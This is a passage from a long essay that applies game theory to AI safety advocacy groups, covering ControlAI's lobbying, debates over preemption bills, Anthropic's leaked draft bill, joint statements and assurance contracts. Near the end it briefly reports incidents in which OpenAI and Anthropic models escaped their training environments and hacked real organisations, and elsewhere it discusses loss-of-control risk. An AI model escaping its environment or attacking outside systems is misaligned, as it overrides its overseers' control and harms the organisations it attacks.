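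The public hadn't heard these fears from the people who held them. But the same sources described an open debate inside both companies about whether to release or even train new models, so employees could hardly have thought they were alone. Anthropic's head of alignment had also written publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, and many employees of frontier companies had signed the statement on pacing. Mills doesn't report what employees thought their colleagues believed. The article is better evidence of a gap between staff and executives, which would remain even if everyone knew about it.

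Politicians may be a better example. Soares says that some members of Congress praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, but that none had been willing to endorse it in public. Each may have underestimated how many colleagues shared the view, or may have known that others shared it and still not wanted to go first. Open discussion has since grown. CeSIA's head cites a tracker that by mid-2026 had found about 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023.

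### Whether plain speech pays for a group on its own

Soares and the originator of ControlAI's campaign think that plain speech already works, even if a group doesn't wait for others to join in. If they are right, the groups are more like the two visiting an official in the earlier harmony game, if both wrongly believed that speaking would lower their payoff by 2 instead of 1. They aren't in a stag hunt, and promises to speak wouldn't help them, because someone would first have to correct their belief about the payoff.

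ControlAI's campaign is the most detailed attempt to do that. A community member who writes as lgonza and a co-author compared it with eight other British campaigns. They disclose that they both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and that they gave ControlAI the chance to comment on the draft.

ControlAI started contacting legislators in December 2024, with no existing contacts and about three people working on the British parliament. It sent cold messages and briefed those who agreed to meet. By May 2026, 125 legislators had signed its statement, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. About 48.5 per cent of the legislators it briefed who were not already supporters signed. The statement says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads want the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. It also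 calls superintelligence a threat to national and global security and asks for binding regulation.

lgonza puts ControlAI's rate at about 94 parliamentarians a year, slightly ahead of the People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on the European Union that signed up 87 in about a year. That comparison flatters ControlAI, because everyone in the People's Pledge total was an MP. ControlAI's 93 Westminster supporters are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so it gained about 35 MPs a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign that counts both MPs and peers, gained about 45 a year, compared with about 70 for ControlAI on the same basis. So ControlAI did well for a tiny team with an unfamiliar subject, though it wasn't the fastest by every measure.

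ControlAI's briefings of lawmakers are strong evidence against the claim that politicians will throw out anyone who mentions extinction. The campaign's originator recalls many experts warning that politicians could not hear about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation. By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States (Andrea, 2026, *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*).

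The success rate is less impressive than it sounds. ControlAI contacted all the legislators, but the rate covers only those who agreed to a meeting, and they were probably more open to the subject than the rest. Signing may also have meant little to some of those who signed. A reader searched for what five of the MPs had said about AI and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence.

Soares's evidence has a similar weakness. Soares and Yudkowsky asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse their book, and five praised it strongly, but most of the elected officials and people working in AI whom they asked declined to comment. Success stories are also more likely to be published, because a group that spoke bluntly and lost its access has little reason to report it.

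The signatures also don't show how much bluntness harms an organisation's standing with other audiences. ControlAI mostly briefed backbenchers and peers, and lgonza found only about one documented meeting with a minister. Groups that advise ministers risk losing invitations that ControlAI never had. ControlAI also drafted a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, which the MP Alex Sobel introduced, but bills of this kind very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister to back the bill, and that the government said it was not the right approach.

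A group that is blunt with backbenchers can apparently win supporters without waiting for other groups to be blunt too, and groups that stay vague with them may simply have overestimated how much bluntness would hurt them. Winning over ministers may still take several groups saying the same thing.

Some employees of AI developers are in a situation closer to a stag hunt. In the comments on *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, one Anthropic employee called a global moratorium a substantial improvement on the present course, and said they would probably quit if large fractions of people at other developers felt the same. This person was already saying such things inside the company, with little social penalty, so only the decision to quit depended on what others did.

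### Saying less because they believe less

The DeepMind researcher who was careful on podcasts asked critics to remember that someone might just disagree with them before concluding that the person was corrupt. The researcher thought a ban had almost no chance politically, and didn't think making AI safe was so hard that every current plan was doomed. An OpenAI employee in the same discussion called the odds of superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades "tiny".

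Even among the leaders at the summit, a quarter put the chance of extinction or disempowerment by 2100 at 14 per cent or less. A group whose staff put it at 5 per cent can sound calmer than Soares without understating its view, and may spend most of its time on other harms. But an official would still want to know about a 5 per cent chance of extinction or disempowerment, so a low estimate justifies a mild tone better than it justifies saying nothing.

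## Whether the organisations share a goal at all

Two groups can agree exactly on how dangerous AI is and still want different laws, allies and audiences. Each may then see the other as a defector, though even complete trust would not unite them. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, goes further and argues that such groups would be wrong to unite.

### The case against a popular movement

Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), opposed plans to organise the public behind AI safety. The argument runs as follows:

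1. Popular movements form around specific demands and judge themselves by whether they win them. Members tend to treat a change of demand as a betrayal.
2. Useful demands in AI safety keep changing because the technology does. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would now be stuck with an unworkable demand.
3. Nothing visible shows whether the risk of extinction has fallen. Road-safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths.
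4. The movement therefore drifts. Politicians satisfy a vague wish for regulation with laws that do little about catastrophe, and more popular causes, such as hostility to big companies, take over.
5. Groups that stayed out suffer too. Opponents dismiss all public support for AI rules as manufactured, and outsiders judge research institutes by the protesters' worst moments.

The worry about manufactured support comes from a Senate vote in 2025, when 99 senators rejected a moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht thinks they rejected it because the public opposition looked spontaneous. If AI safety funders had organised that opposition, supporters of the moratorium could have pointed to the funding. He prefers narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, such as Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

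The claim that demands go out of date is weaker than it looks. The landmine campaign kept a single demand throughout, and a ban on superintelligence wouldn't expire with each new model. Leicht wrote that AI safety had no goal as ambitious as taking Britain out of the European Union, but within about two months a public statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence. A demand for risk clarity wouldn't expire either, since people would still need an honest account of the risks as the facts changed. That demand might not draw a large protest, though.

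Expert groups do sometimes suffer for their associations. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, hired the television producer John Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) reports that this happened after podcast clips appeared in which Sherman called burning down the labs the right response to the AI race. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would want to shut the technology down. The episode embarrassed the center, but it doesn't show that officials stopped listening to experts, which is the harm Leicht predicts. Leicht accepts that a radical flank can help moderates, but only if the public can tell the two apart, which shared funders make harder.

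### One large bet or several

*The Flood* (Leicht, 2026) discusses the groups that lobby and spend money on elections. Employees of AI developers were about to become rich as their companies went public, and many would want to influence policy. Only a handful of organisations in Washington could put their money to use, and most of those followed the same strategy. Leicht wanted many more organisations, with different politics and policies, to compete for the money.

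One reason not to unite the movement is that nobody knows which policy would work, so a united movement might get Congress to pass a law that fails in practice. Another is that politicians listen to different people. A Republican outsider may refuse to meet a donor with roots in the Democratic establishment, and a left-wing populist may refuse to meet a group with ties to AI companies. Concentrated money also attracts opponents. In a 2026 Democratic primary in New York, the Public First network spent heavily to elect Alex Bores, a champion of AI safety, and the industry-backed Leading the Future spent heavily to stop him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start.

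Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, had made a more general version of this last point in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He argued that AI safety groups gather money and influence to an unusual degree, and that the world pushes back against anyone who does so, whatever their motives. He recommended work that outsiders would see as more legitimate, such as informing the public. A later commenter thought the advice had aged badly, because any issue that becomes prominent in American politics now polarises people anyway.

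Leicht also reports the case for consolidation. Its supporters say that Democrats will lead any regulation of technology, and that no Democrat can build a majority or win an election against unions, child-safety groups, industry and public opinion. They conclude that donors should support the existing alliance, with one strategy and one pool of money, or give to some other cause. Leicht takes this seriously but thinks it overrates what extra money can do. He argues that making politicians care about an issue is fairly cheap, while getting them elected is so hard that even $19 million wasn't enough for Bores. He would make politicians of every kind care about the issue before spending more on elections. But one primary with a strong favourite is weak evidence of how little money can do in elections.

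Who is right depends on how the groups' efforts combine. Suppose five separate campaigns each have a 20 per cent chance of finding a message that wins over Congress, and one success is enough. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67 per cent, so merging them makes sense only if the merged campaign would have a better chance than that. But if Congress responds only to a campaign as large as all five together, the separate campaigns achieve nothing, so the groups are in a stag hunt.

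Leicht's approach works better for finding a message than for the final vote on a bill. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and he expects different groups to win over different senators, with arguments suited to each. The groups would be like Rousseau's hunters, standing at different posts around the same deer. They could keep their separate messages, but they would eventually have to accept the same bill.

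### Which harms to put first

Groups also disagree about which issues to raise first with the public. Transformer argues for starting with jobs, children, surveillance and data centres. A March 2026 protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office drew at most a couple of hundred people, and in a 2025 Seismic poll every demographic group put existential risk at the bottom of its list of AI concerns. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that AI safety can't match the industry's money without allies who have power of their own. Large protests will be about what McCoy calls the "symptoms" of a few unaccountable investors and executives controlling the technology. Sherman, whose main worry is extinction, thinks campaigners have to take "side roads" to reach that subject.

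Leicht fears that a movement about everything would push existential risk out of whatever law eventually passed. Transformer replies that the risk is already the lowest priority and may need a coalition to be included at all. Both are predictions about what happens after people join. Someone who joins because they are worried about losing their job may go on to learn about loss of control, as Transformer hopes, but someone fighting a data centre over its water use may win and leave without ever hearing about it.

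Starting with jobs is compatible with risk clarity if the group goes on to say that it fears something much worse. That step may be easiest for a group that starts with cyberattacks, because they already happen and the same abilities could make a system that escapes control far more dangerous.

Neither side in this dispute seems to be waiting for the other. Sherman would presumably still start with local worries if every other group led with extinction, and Soares leads with extinction even when nobody else does. Each thinks their own approach works better, so neither would have a reason to change if the other promised to cooperate.

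### Two camps or two plans

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against building superintelligence, thinks the disagreement is about more than messaging. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark (2025) divided the community into two camps. Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, as safely as possible. Camp B opposes any race to build it. He associates Camp A with voluntary commitments by companies, and Camp B with binding standards like those for medicines.

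Two public statements show the division. In 2023, people from both camps, including Amodei, Hassabis and Altman, signed a statement about the risk of extinction. Tegmark offered the 2025 statement against superintelligence to the heads of all the American frontier companies, but none signed. One employee of a leading company told Tegmark he would have signed but feared for his career. That employee might well be in a stag hunt with like-minded colleagues.

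Others refused to sign because they disagreed. An OpenAI employee replied that nobody had defined superintelligence well enough to ban it, and that a prohibition would drive development into secrecy. The employee still encouraged colleagues who supported the statement to sign it, and expected that they would not be harmed professionally. Another reader, who had signed in 2023, objected to making such a decision depend on public support. A third fitted neither camp, and wanted to try for global coordination while also preparing for it to fail.

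*Plan 1 and Plan 2* (2025), a reply to Tegmark, describes two plans rather than two sides. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make the outcome as good as possible if the race continues. Someone can work on one and be glad that others work on the other. The author thinks Plan 2 gets far more money, so even people who put more hope in it might do more good by supporting Plan 1. The author also thinks some people support Plan 2 mainly for status and then find reasons to believe in it, and that their reluctance to endorse Plan 1 spreads to sincere supporters.

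The post suggests distinguishing a stag hunt from a disagreement by asking supporters of Plan 2 whether an international halt would be better than the present race, leaving aside how likely it is. Someone who says yes but thinks a halt is hopeless may be a stag hunter who doubts the others, and would have reason to join if enough of them did. Someone who expects a halt to make things worse would stay out even if everyone else joined.

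A commenter who works mostly on Plan 1 listed reasons why others reject it. A long pause might become unstable, or create a bureaucracy that stifles useful innovation. World leaders might not agree to one until they have seen a frightening demonstration, which someone would first have to build. People also disagree about whether AI that accepts correction is hard to make, whether AI abilities would increase suddenly, and whether AI might turn out to be at least slightly kind. The commenter knew the arguments on each of these technical questions but wasn't more than 75 per cent sure of any answer.

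Another commenter doubted that the plans are as compatible as the post suggests, because someone who is confident they can make AI safe may want to go faster. If so, every success for Plan 2 makes Plan 1 harder, and its supporters have a conflict of interest.

### The campaign against the Trahan–Obernolte draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Leicht, it would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and increased funding for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In return, it would have preempted, or overridden, many state laws on AI development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported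 that the preemption would last three years and that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says that the June draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which the same two representatives introduced in July. FRONTIER still overrides state laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53, but not state child-safety laws.

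Several prominent safety groups rejected the June draft, mainly because of preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is connected to the Public First network, ran advertisements against Trahan. The advertisements linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht, who admits he liked the draft, complains that the campaign never mentioned what the draft would do for safety.

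Each of the possible explanations predicts something different:

| Explanation | What the groups should have done |
|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Held back for fear of being alone, and supported the draft once enough others did |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Hoped that others would get the draft passed, while staying clear of it themselves |
| Honest disagreement | Opposed the draft even if every other safety group supported it |

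Honest disagreement best explains why the group paid for advertisements against the bill's sponsor. A group that secretly wanted the bill to pass, but was afraid to support it alone, would not have paid for them. A free rider would also have avoided them, because it needs the bill to pass and would keep any criticism mild.

The disagreement was partly about whether to wait. According to Leicht, the groups thought that new state laws and growing public concern would get them a better deal later. Suppose the draft was worth 4 to them, a stronger law would be worth 8, and ending up with neither would be worth 1. Waiting is then better if the chance of the stronger law is above 43 per cent. Two groups that share every goal and trust each other completely can still disagree about the draft if they estimate that chance differently. A group that puts it at 60 per cent values waiting at 5.2 and should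 oppose the draft, while one that puts it at 30 per cent values waiting at 3.1 and should support it.

Both have some historical support. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress is most likely to act when an industry fears a growing number of state laws more than any single federal rule. The best moment seems to be after conflicting state laws have started to multiply but before they are entrenched. Waiting should therefore strengthen the advocates' position for a while and then weaken it.

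People also disagreed about whether any concession would justify accepting preemption. Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, argued that states working in parallel find solutions that a single regulator would miss, so Congress should set a minimum and let states go further. LawAI, a legal research group, warned against delay because the government was already restraining AI companies through powers not designed for frontier AI, with doubtful legality and no due process. It wanted legislation to fix this as soon as possible.

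The coalition that had defeated the 2025 moratorium included unions, child-safety groups and right-wing populists. Leicht thinks most of them would never accept preemption in exchange for rules on catastrophic risk. A safety group that backed the draft would have risked losing these allies. Perhaps some safety groups privately liked the draft and opposed it only to keep their allies. They would then have been cooperating in one joint effort at the expense of another, which an outsider could easily mistake for a failure to cooperate at all. A broad coalition can also block a bill more easily than it can write one, because its members only have to oppose the same text, even if for different reasons.

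Whatever their motive, the advertisements did little to clarify the risks, since viewers would have learned nothing from them about loss of control. The draft bill came about partly because the evidence of danger had become clearer. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and according to LawAI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, had motivated her to support the bill.

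### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic is a developer, so it falls outside the movement as defined here, but many advocates had counted on it to push for strong rules. Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* that in June 2026 the company asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it first passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices.

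Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators.

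Advocates compared it unfavourably with FRONTIER. Hashim collected their main objections:

- Evaluators would need no licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- The court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it didn't have to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.
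- State legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, so dangerous models might become harder to stop than they already were.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, thought a law that overrode state rules should at least be able to evolve.

Hashim did credit the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER's on company security, failures of containment and AI that automates AI research.

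Anthropic first defended the draft. Its spokesperson called the contents "sensible policies" that Congress should act on, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Days later, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In his statement, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Cimino also said that lawmakers had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic hoped to see in law. The damage thresholds came from California law, and he agreed it was probably time to reconsider them.

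Cimino conceded less on blocking models. He wanted courts to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent risks from chemicals, and said the legal bar shouldn't be so high that nobody ever used the power to block a model. But he thought courts should apply a meaningful standard to prevent abuse of that power. Mowshowitz replied that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards.

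Amodei renewed his call for federal rules on November 30. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reported that his proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. A week later, Amodei acknowledged mistakes over the leaked draft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports him as saying that some congressional offices had requested the text, that he hadn't read it, and that his team had gone beyond its task.

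If Anthropic had been in a stag hunt, it would have wanted strong rules but asked for less because it doubted that enough legislators would support them. Cimino said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any law that didn't also limit regulation. But FRONTIER already had sponsors from both parties, so Anthropic could have backed a stronger bill without going first.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would want the reputation of favouring tough rules while quietly seeking lighter ones for itself. Anthropic's private text was weaker than the standard it had set in public, and the company promised changes only after the leak. Both Hashim and Mowshowitz suspected that Anthropic had put its business interests first.

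A company that honestly disagreed with its critics would have kept defending the disputed terms after they became public, as Cimino did on the role of the courts. As Hashim notes, the executive branch had already targeted Anthropic, so the company had reason to fear abuse of a blocking power, although that fear also suits its business. The record on preemption therefore best fits a prisoner's dilemma, while the record on the blocking power fits honest disagreement at least as well.

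Another possible explanation, if Amodei's account is right, is that the company never settled on what it wanted. Game theory usually treats an organisation as one player, but by his account one team wrote a bill that the chief executive hadn't read. But his account is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's first defence of the draft, and he had an obvious reason to distance himself from it.

Several advocates criticised the draft by name within days, although doing so could offend Anthropic, a powerful company whose staff may soon be major donors. Free riders would have left the criticism to someone else. The critics also presented FRONTIER as the better bill, although it overrides state laws too. They, at least, seem to have been open to accepting preemption in exchange for a strong enough law.

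### Agreeing on the danger without agreeing on the law

The 2023 statement shows that people with opposing plans can describe the danger together. It was easy to sign partly because it left out how likely extinction was and how soon it might come, which are the questions that divide the commenters on *Plan 1 and Plan 2*. Risk clarity doesn't require them to settle these questions. A supporter of a ban and a supporter of careful development could each tell an official what they expect, how sure they are, and which facts they dispute. The official would learn more from this than from a vaguer text both could sign.

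Leicht's variety of groups could even help, because if a national-security group that accepts preemption and a union-backed group that opposes it both describe loss of control in the same way, an official has less reason to suspect either of inventing the danger to win support for its bill. But competition could also make the groups' messages less accurate, because donors and voters may reward the message that moves them most. Leicht told Transformer that he is wary of explaining existential risk to people without the background to judge it, and that he sees a huge gap between insiders and everyone else but has no solution to it.

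Policy and clarity can't be separated completely, because people judge a warning partly by what the speaker asks for. Soares made that argument about SB 1047, and it applies to Anthropic too. A legislator who hears Amodei describe a catastrophe and then reads a draft that makes dangerous models hard to block may conclude that he doesn't mean it.

Some people also have an honest reason not to want the public better informed. Someone who thinks a ban would be disastrous, and expects frightened voters to demand one, may prefer to say little about extinction. Promises from other groups to speak plainly would worry that person more. Risk clarity is a shared goal only among people who would want the public to understand the danger even if voters then chose a policy they opposed.

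## Messages, joint statements and conditional pledges

Suppose several groups want the public to understand the danger, and each holds back only because it doubts the others will speak out. They could tell one another what they intend to do, sign a joint public statement, or pledge to speak out if enough others make the same pledge. A funder could also reward them for speaking out.

### Whether a promise tells a partner anything

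Talk is the cheapest of these. Both players in a stag hunt do best with stag, so a hunter who promises to hunt it seems to have no reason to lie. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that he sometimes does. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, sets out Aumann's example:

| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 9 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 8 | 7 |

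A hunter who has already decided on hare gets 8 if his partner hunts stag and 7 if his partner hunts hare. He wants his partner to hunt stag, so he will promise to hunt stag too, whatever he intends. The partner can work this out, and so learns nothing from the promise. With the 4/3/0 payoffs, a hare is worth 3 either way, and a hare hunter has nothing to gain by lying. But if a lone hare hunter does slightly better because he has no competition, as Skyrms allowed, Aumann's argument applies.

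Joseph Farrell, another economist, found the argument compelling if a player chooses before speaking, but much less clear if the player speaks before choosing. A player who hasn't yet chosen and expects to be believed does best to promise to hunt stag and then do so.

Experimenters have tested this by letting players make non-binding announcements of their intentions before they choose. In some experiments both players sent a message, and in others only one did.

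| Experiment | Who sends a message | Does a hare hunter gain if the other hunts stag? | Both hunt stag, without messages | Both hunt stag, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | One player | No | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | Both | No | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | Both | No | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | Both | Yes | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness | One player | Yes | 16% | 86% |

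The first two rows come from *Communication in coordination games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) and cover the last 11 of 22 rounds. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) compared two games with 160 volunteers in Manchester. When both players had announced stag, they both hunted it 93 per cent of the time in the game where a hare paid the same whatever the other player did, but only 25 per cent of the time in the game with Aumann's kind of payoffs. In that second game, messages also raised the share of cases in which one player hunted stag while the other hunted hare, from 27 to 47 per cent.

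The Manchester result appears to support Aumann, but Charness got the opposite result in Barcelona. One player in each pair wrote down what they intended to hunt, and then both chose. When the message promised stag, both players hunted it nine times out of ten. Charness also tried Clark and colleagues' second set of payoffs, still with one written message, and both players hunted stag 84 per cent of the time. So the payoffs alone can't explain what happened in Manchester. Charness suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, that people may trust a written note more than a computer message, or that the two groups of students had different expectations of their partners.

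Farrell's point about timing had more support. When players knew that the sender had already chosen, both hunted stag only 38 per cent of the time, though some groups of six cooperated almost throughout while cooperation collapsed in others. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma, in which 79 per cent of senders promised to cooperate but only about one in ten of them kept the promise. Promises can therefore help groups in a stag hunt, but groups in a prisoner's dilemma will make the same promises and mostly break them.

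Players who communicate honestly can also settle on hare. In a third game, Clark and colleagues set the payoffs so that hare hunters preferred their partners to hunt hare too, so nobody had a reason to lie. Players mostly kept their agreements. But hunting hare together was worth 900 points and hunting stag together only 1,000, and the proportion of players announcing stag fell from 65 to 45 per cent over ten rounds. Advocacy groups might likewise sincerely tell each other that they would rather stay mild.

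Aumann's argument applies to advocacy groups whenever a group that speaks mildly benefits from others speaking plainly, which is the case if clarity is a public good. A group's record is then a better guide than its assurances. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words* compared the two in the laboratory and found that seeing a partner's previous move works better than talk in games where talk shouldn't be credible. Advocacy groups also have to specify what "stag" means, which the students didn't because it had only one meaning in the laboratory. A group that has promised to be frank about the risks can keep its promise with one sentence about misuse, so its partners need to know which statements it intends to make.

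### Why it matters who else heard

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose an organiser emails two groups to say that a minister wants to hear the full case about AI. With the 4/3/0 payoffs, each group should speak plainly only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that the other will. If three in ten emails go to spam, a group that has read the message is only 70 per cent sure that the other has, so both groups stay mild even when both have read it. If the organiser instead tells them at a meeting they both attend, each can see the other listening, and both can speak plainly.

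Michael Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001) explains public ceremonies as a way to create common knowledge. People who watch a coronation together learn that everyone else has seen it too, which they could not learn from any number of private letters. Chwe also found that companies whose products are more attractive when other people use them pay extra per viewer to advertise on the most popular programmes, because viewers know that many others are watching.

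Something like this may have happened among developers on September 12, 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published his call for pacing at 10 a.m. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, endorsed it an hour later, followed by Altman at 12.30 and Hassabis at 7 p.m. Four rivals who had each been waiting for someone else to go first might behave like this, but the pressure they shared could also explain the timing. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a dire warning, and legislators were demanding action. Hassabis endorsed only the direction and said the details needed work, so what became common knowledge was fairly vague.

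Publicity can also backfire. If an organiser invites forty-five groups to sign a plain statement and only six do, everyone knows that everyone else has seen how few signed, which does more damage than a private failure would have.

### Four public statements

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety organised a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, though signing didn't commit them to do anything. Advocates who might have seemed alone when they mentioned extinction to officials could now point to those signatories.

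Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit five months after the statement on extinction risk, and ControlAI's statement for legislators still relies on the fact that the earlier signatories consider extinction a priority. But ChatGPT had already made politicians pay attention to AI, so the earlier statement's effect is hard to isolate. Hardly any submissions to the UN's AI dialogue three years later mentioned extinction, so the statement didn't make the subject routine.

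The stated aim of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* is "to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to build it. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that its development will be safe and controllable. The signers ranged from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The number of signatures passed 50,000 early on and later reached 71,390. The organisers also released polling that put public agreement at 64 per cent and support for the status quo at 5 per cent. Such figures can correct a mistaken belief that a view is rare.

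A prince risks very little by signing, while the employee who told Tegmark that he feared for his career would have risked more, and his colleagues would have learned more from seeing his name. There is little evidence of what the statement changed. Berkowitz mentions that by September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal and a British MP had introduced a bill with a similar aim, but ControlAI was already lobbying for such laws before the statement existed.

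The third statement, also from 2025, was the call for red lines, which CeSIA helped to organise. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, and left them to choose the limits. CeSIA had expected this demand to suit a coalition, because even rival states share an interest in preventing the worst outcomes and most AI companies had already accepted the principle at a summit in Seoul. CeSIA also acknowledged that existing red lines were too vague to put into practice. More than seventy organisations signed the call, which named dangers such as engineered pandemics. Their signatures didn't predict what they would later tell officials, since most of the groups behind the joint submission that named no risks at all had signed.

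Employees of AI companies took a larger risk in July 2026, when they published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown. They asked only for the ability to brake if necessary, not for a pause, as The Decoder points out. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signers on the first day, when 267 of the 1,134 had signed anonymously. Almost a quarter thus hid their names, even though the text was mild and senior figures including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist had also signed it (Fortune, 2026). Some may have wanted privacy, but the number suggests that signing still felt risky to many. Colleagues can see from an anonymous signature that somebody agrees, but they can't tell whom they could count on.

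A week later, Congressman Josh Gottheimer announced his support in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), citing both the statement and recent incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations. The incidents might have persuaded him even without the statement, and they probably persuaded many of the signers too.

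### Pledges that take effect only if enough people sign

A statement shows what people think, while an assurance contract also removes the danger of acting alone. It is a pledge that binds only if enough others make it too. Ten advocacy groups, of which eight have to speak plainly before officials listen, could use one as follows:

1. They agree on the exact text that each will publish.
2. Each group that is willing signs privately and sends its signature to someone they all trust.
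3. If fewer than eight have signed by the deadline, the trusted person destroys the signatures and nobody publishes anything.
4. If eight or more have signed, all the signers publish on the same day.

A group that signs the pledge gets 4 if the effort succeeds and keeps its 3 if it fails. Without the pledge, when each of the others was 80 per cent likely to join, speaking was worth 2.95, slightly less than the 3 from staying mild. Signing is worth 3.74, because the group still gets 3 in the 26 per cent of cases where the effort fails. Even if the chance of success were one in ten, signing would be worth 3.1.

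The contract still doesn't guarantee success. A group that expects nobody else to sign gains nothing by signing, so ten groups with that expectation may all leave it unsigned. If reading and approving the text takes staff time worth 0.05, a group will do so only if it sees at least a 5 per cent chance of success.

In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a way to deal with this, called a dominant assurance contract. The organiser promises to pay everyone who signed if the pledge falls short. Suppose the payment is worth 0.1 to each signer:

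| | At least seven of the others join | Fewer than seven join |
|---|---|---|
| **Speak without a contract** | 4 | 0 |
| **Sign an ordinary assurance contract** | 4 | 3 |
| **Sign Tabarrok's version** | 4 | 3.1 |
| **Stay mild** | 3 | 3 |

Under Tabarrok's version, each group does better by signing than by staying mild, whatever the others do. Everyone should therefore sign, and the organiser should never have to pay. A funder who offered this would risk paying 0.1 to at most seven groups.

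Officials need to hear from only eight of the ten groups, so each group may still try to free ride by not signing and hoping that eight others will. The organiser can prevent this by requiring all ten signatures. With the bonus, signing is then again the best choice whatever the others do, but any one group can block the whole effort by refusing.

A group might do that because it sincerely thinks a blunt statement would backfire. If it values the joint statement at 2, less than the 3 it has now, a bonus of 0.1 won't persuade it to help the pledge succeed. It might still sign to collect the bonus if it were more than about 91 per cent sure that the pledge would fail. Tabarrok's contract only addresses doubts about partners, so it can't resolve this group's doubts about the text.

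### Insurance and a secret vote

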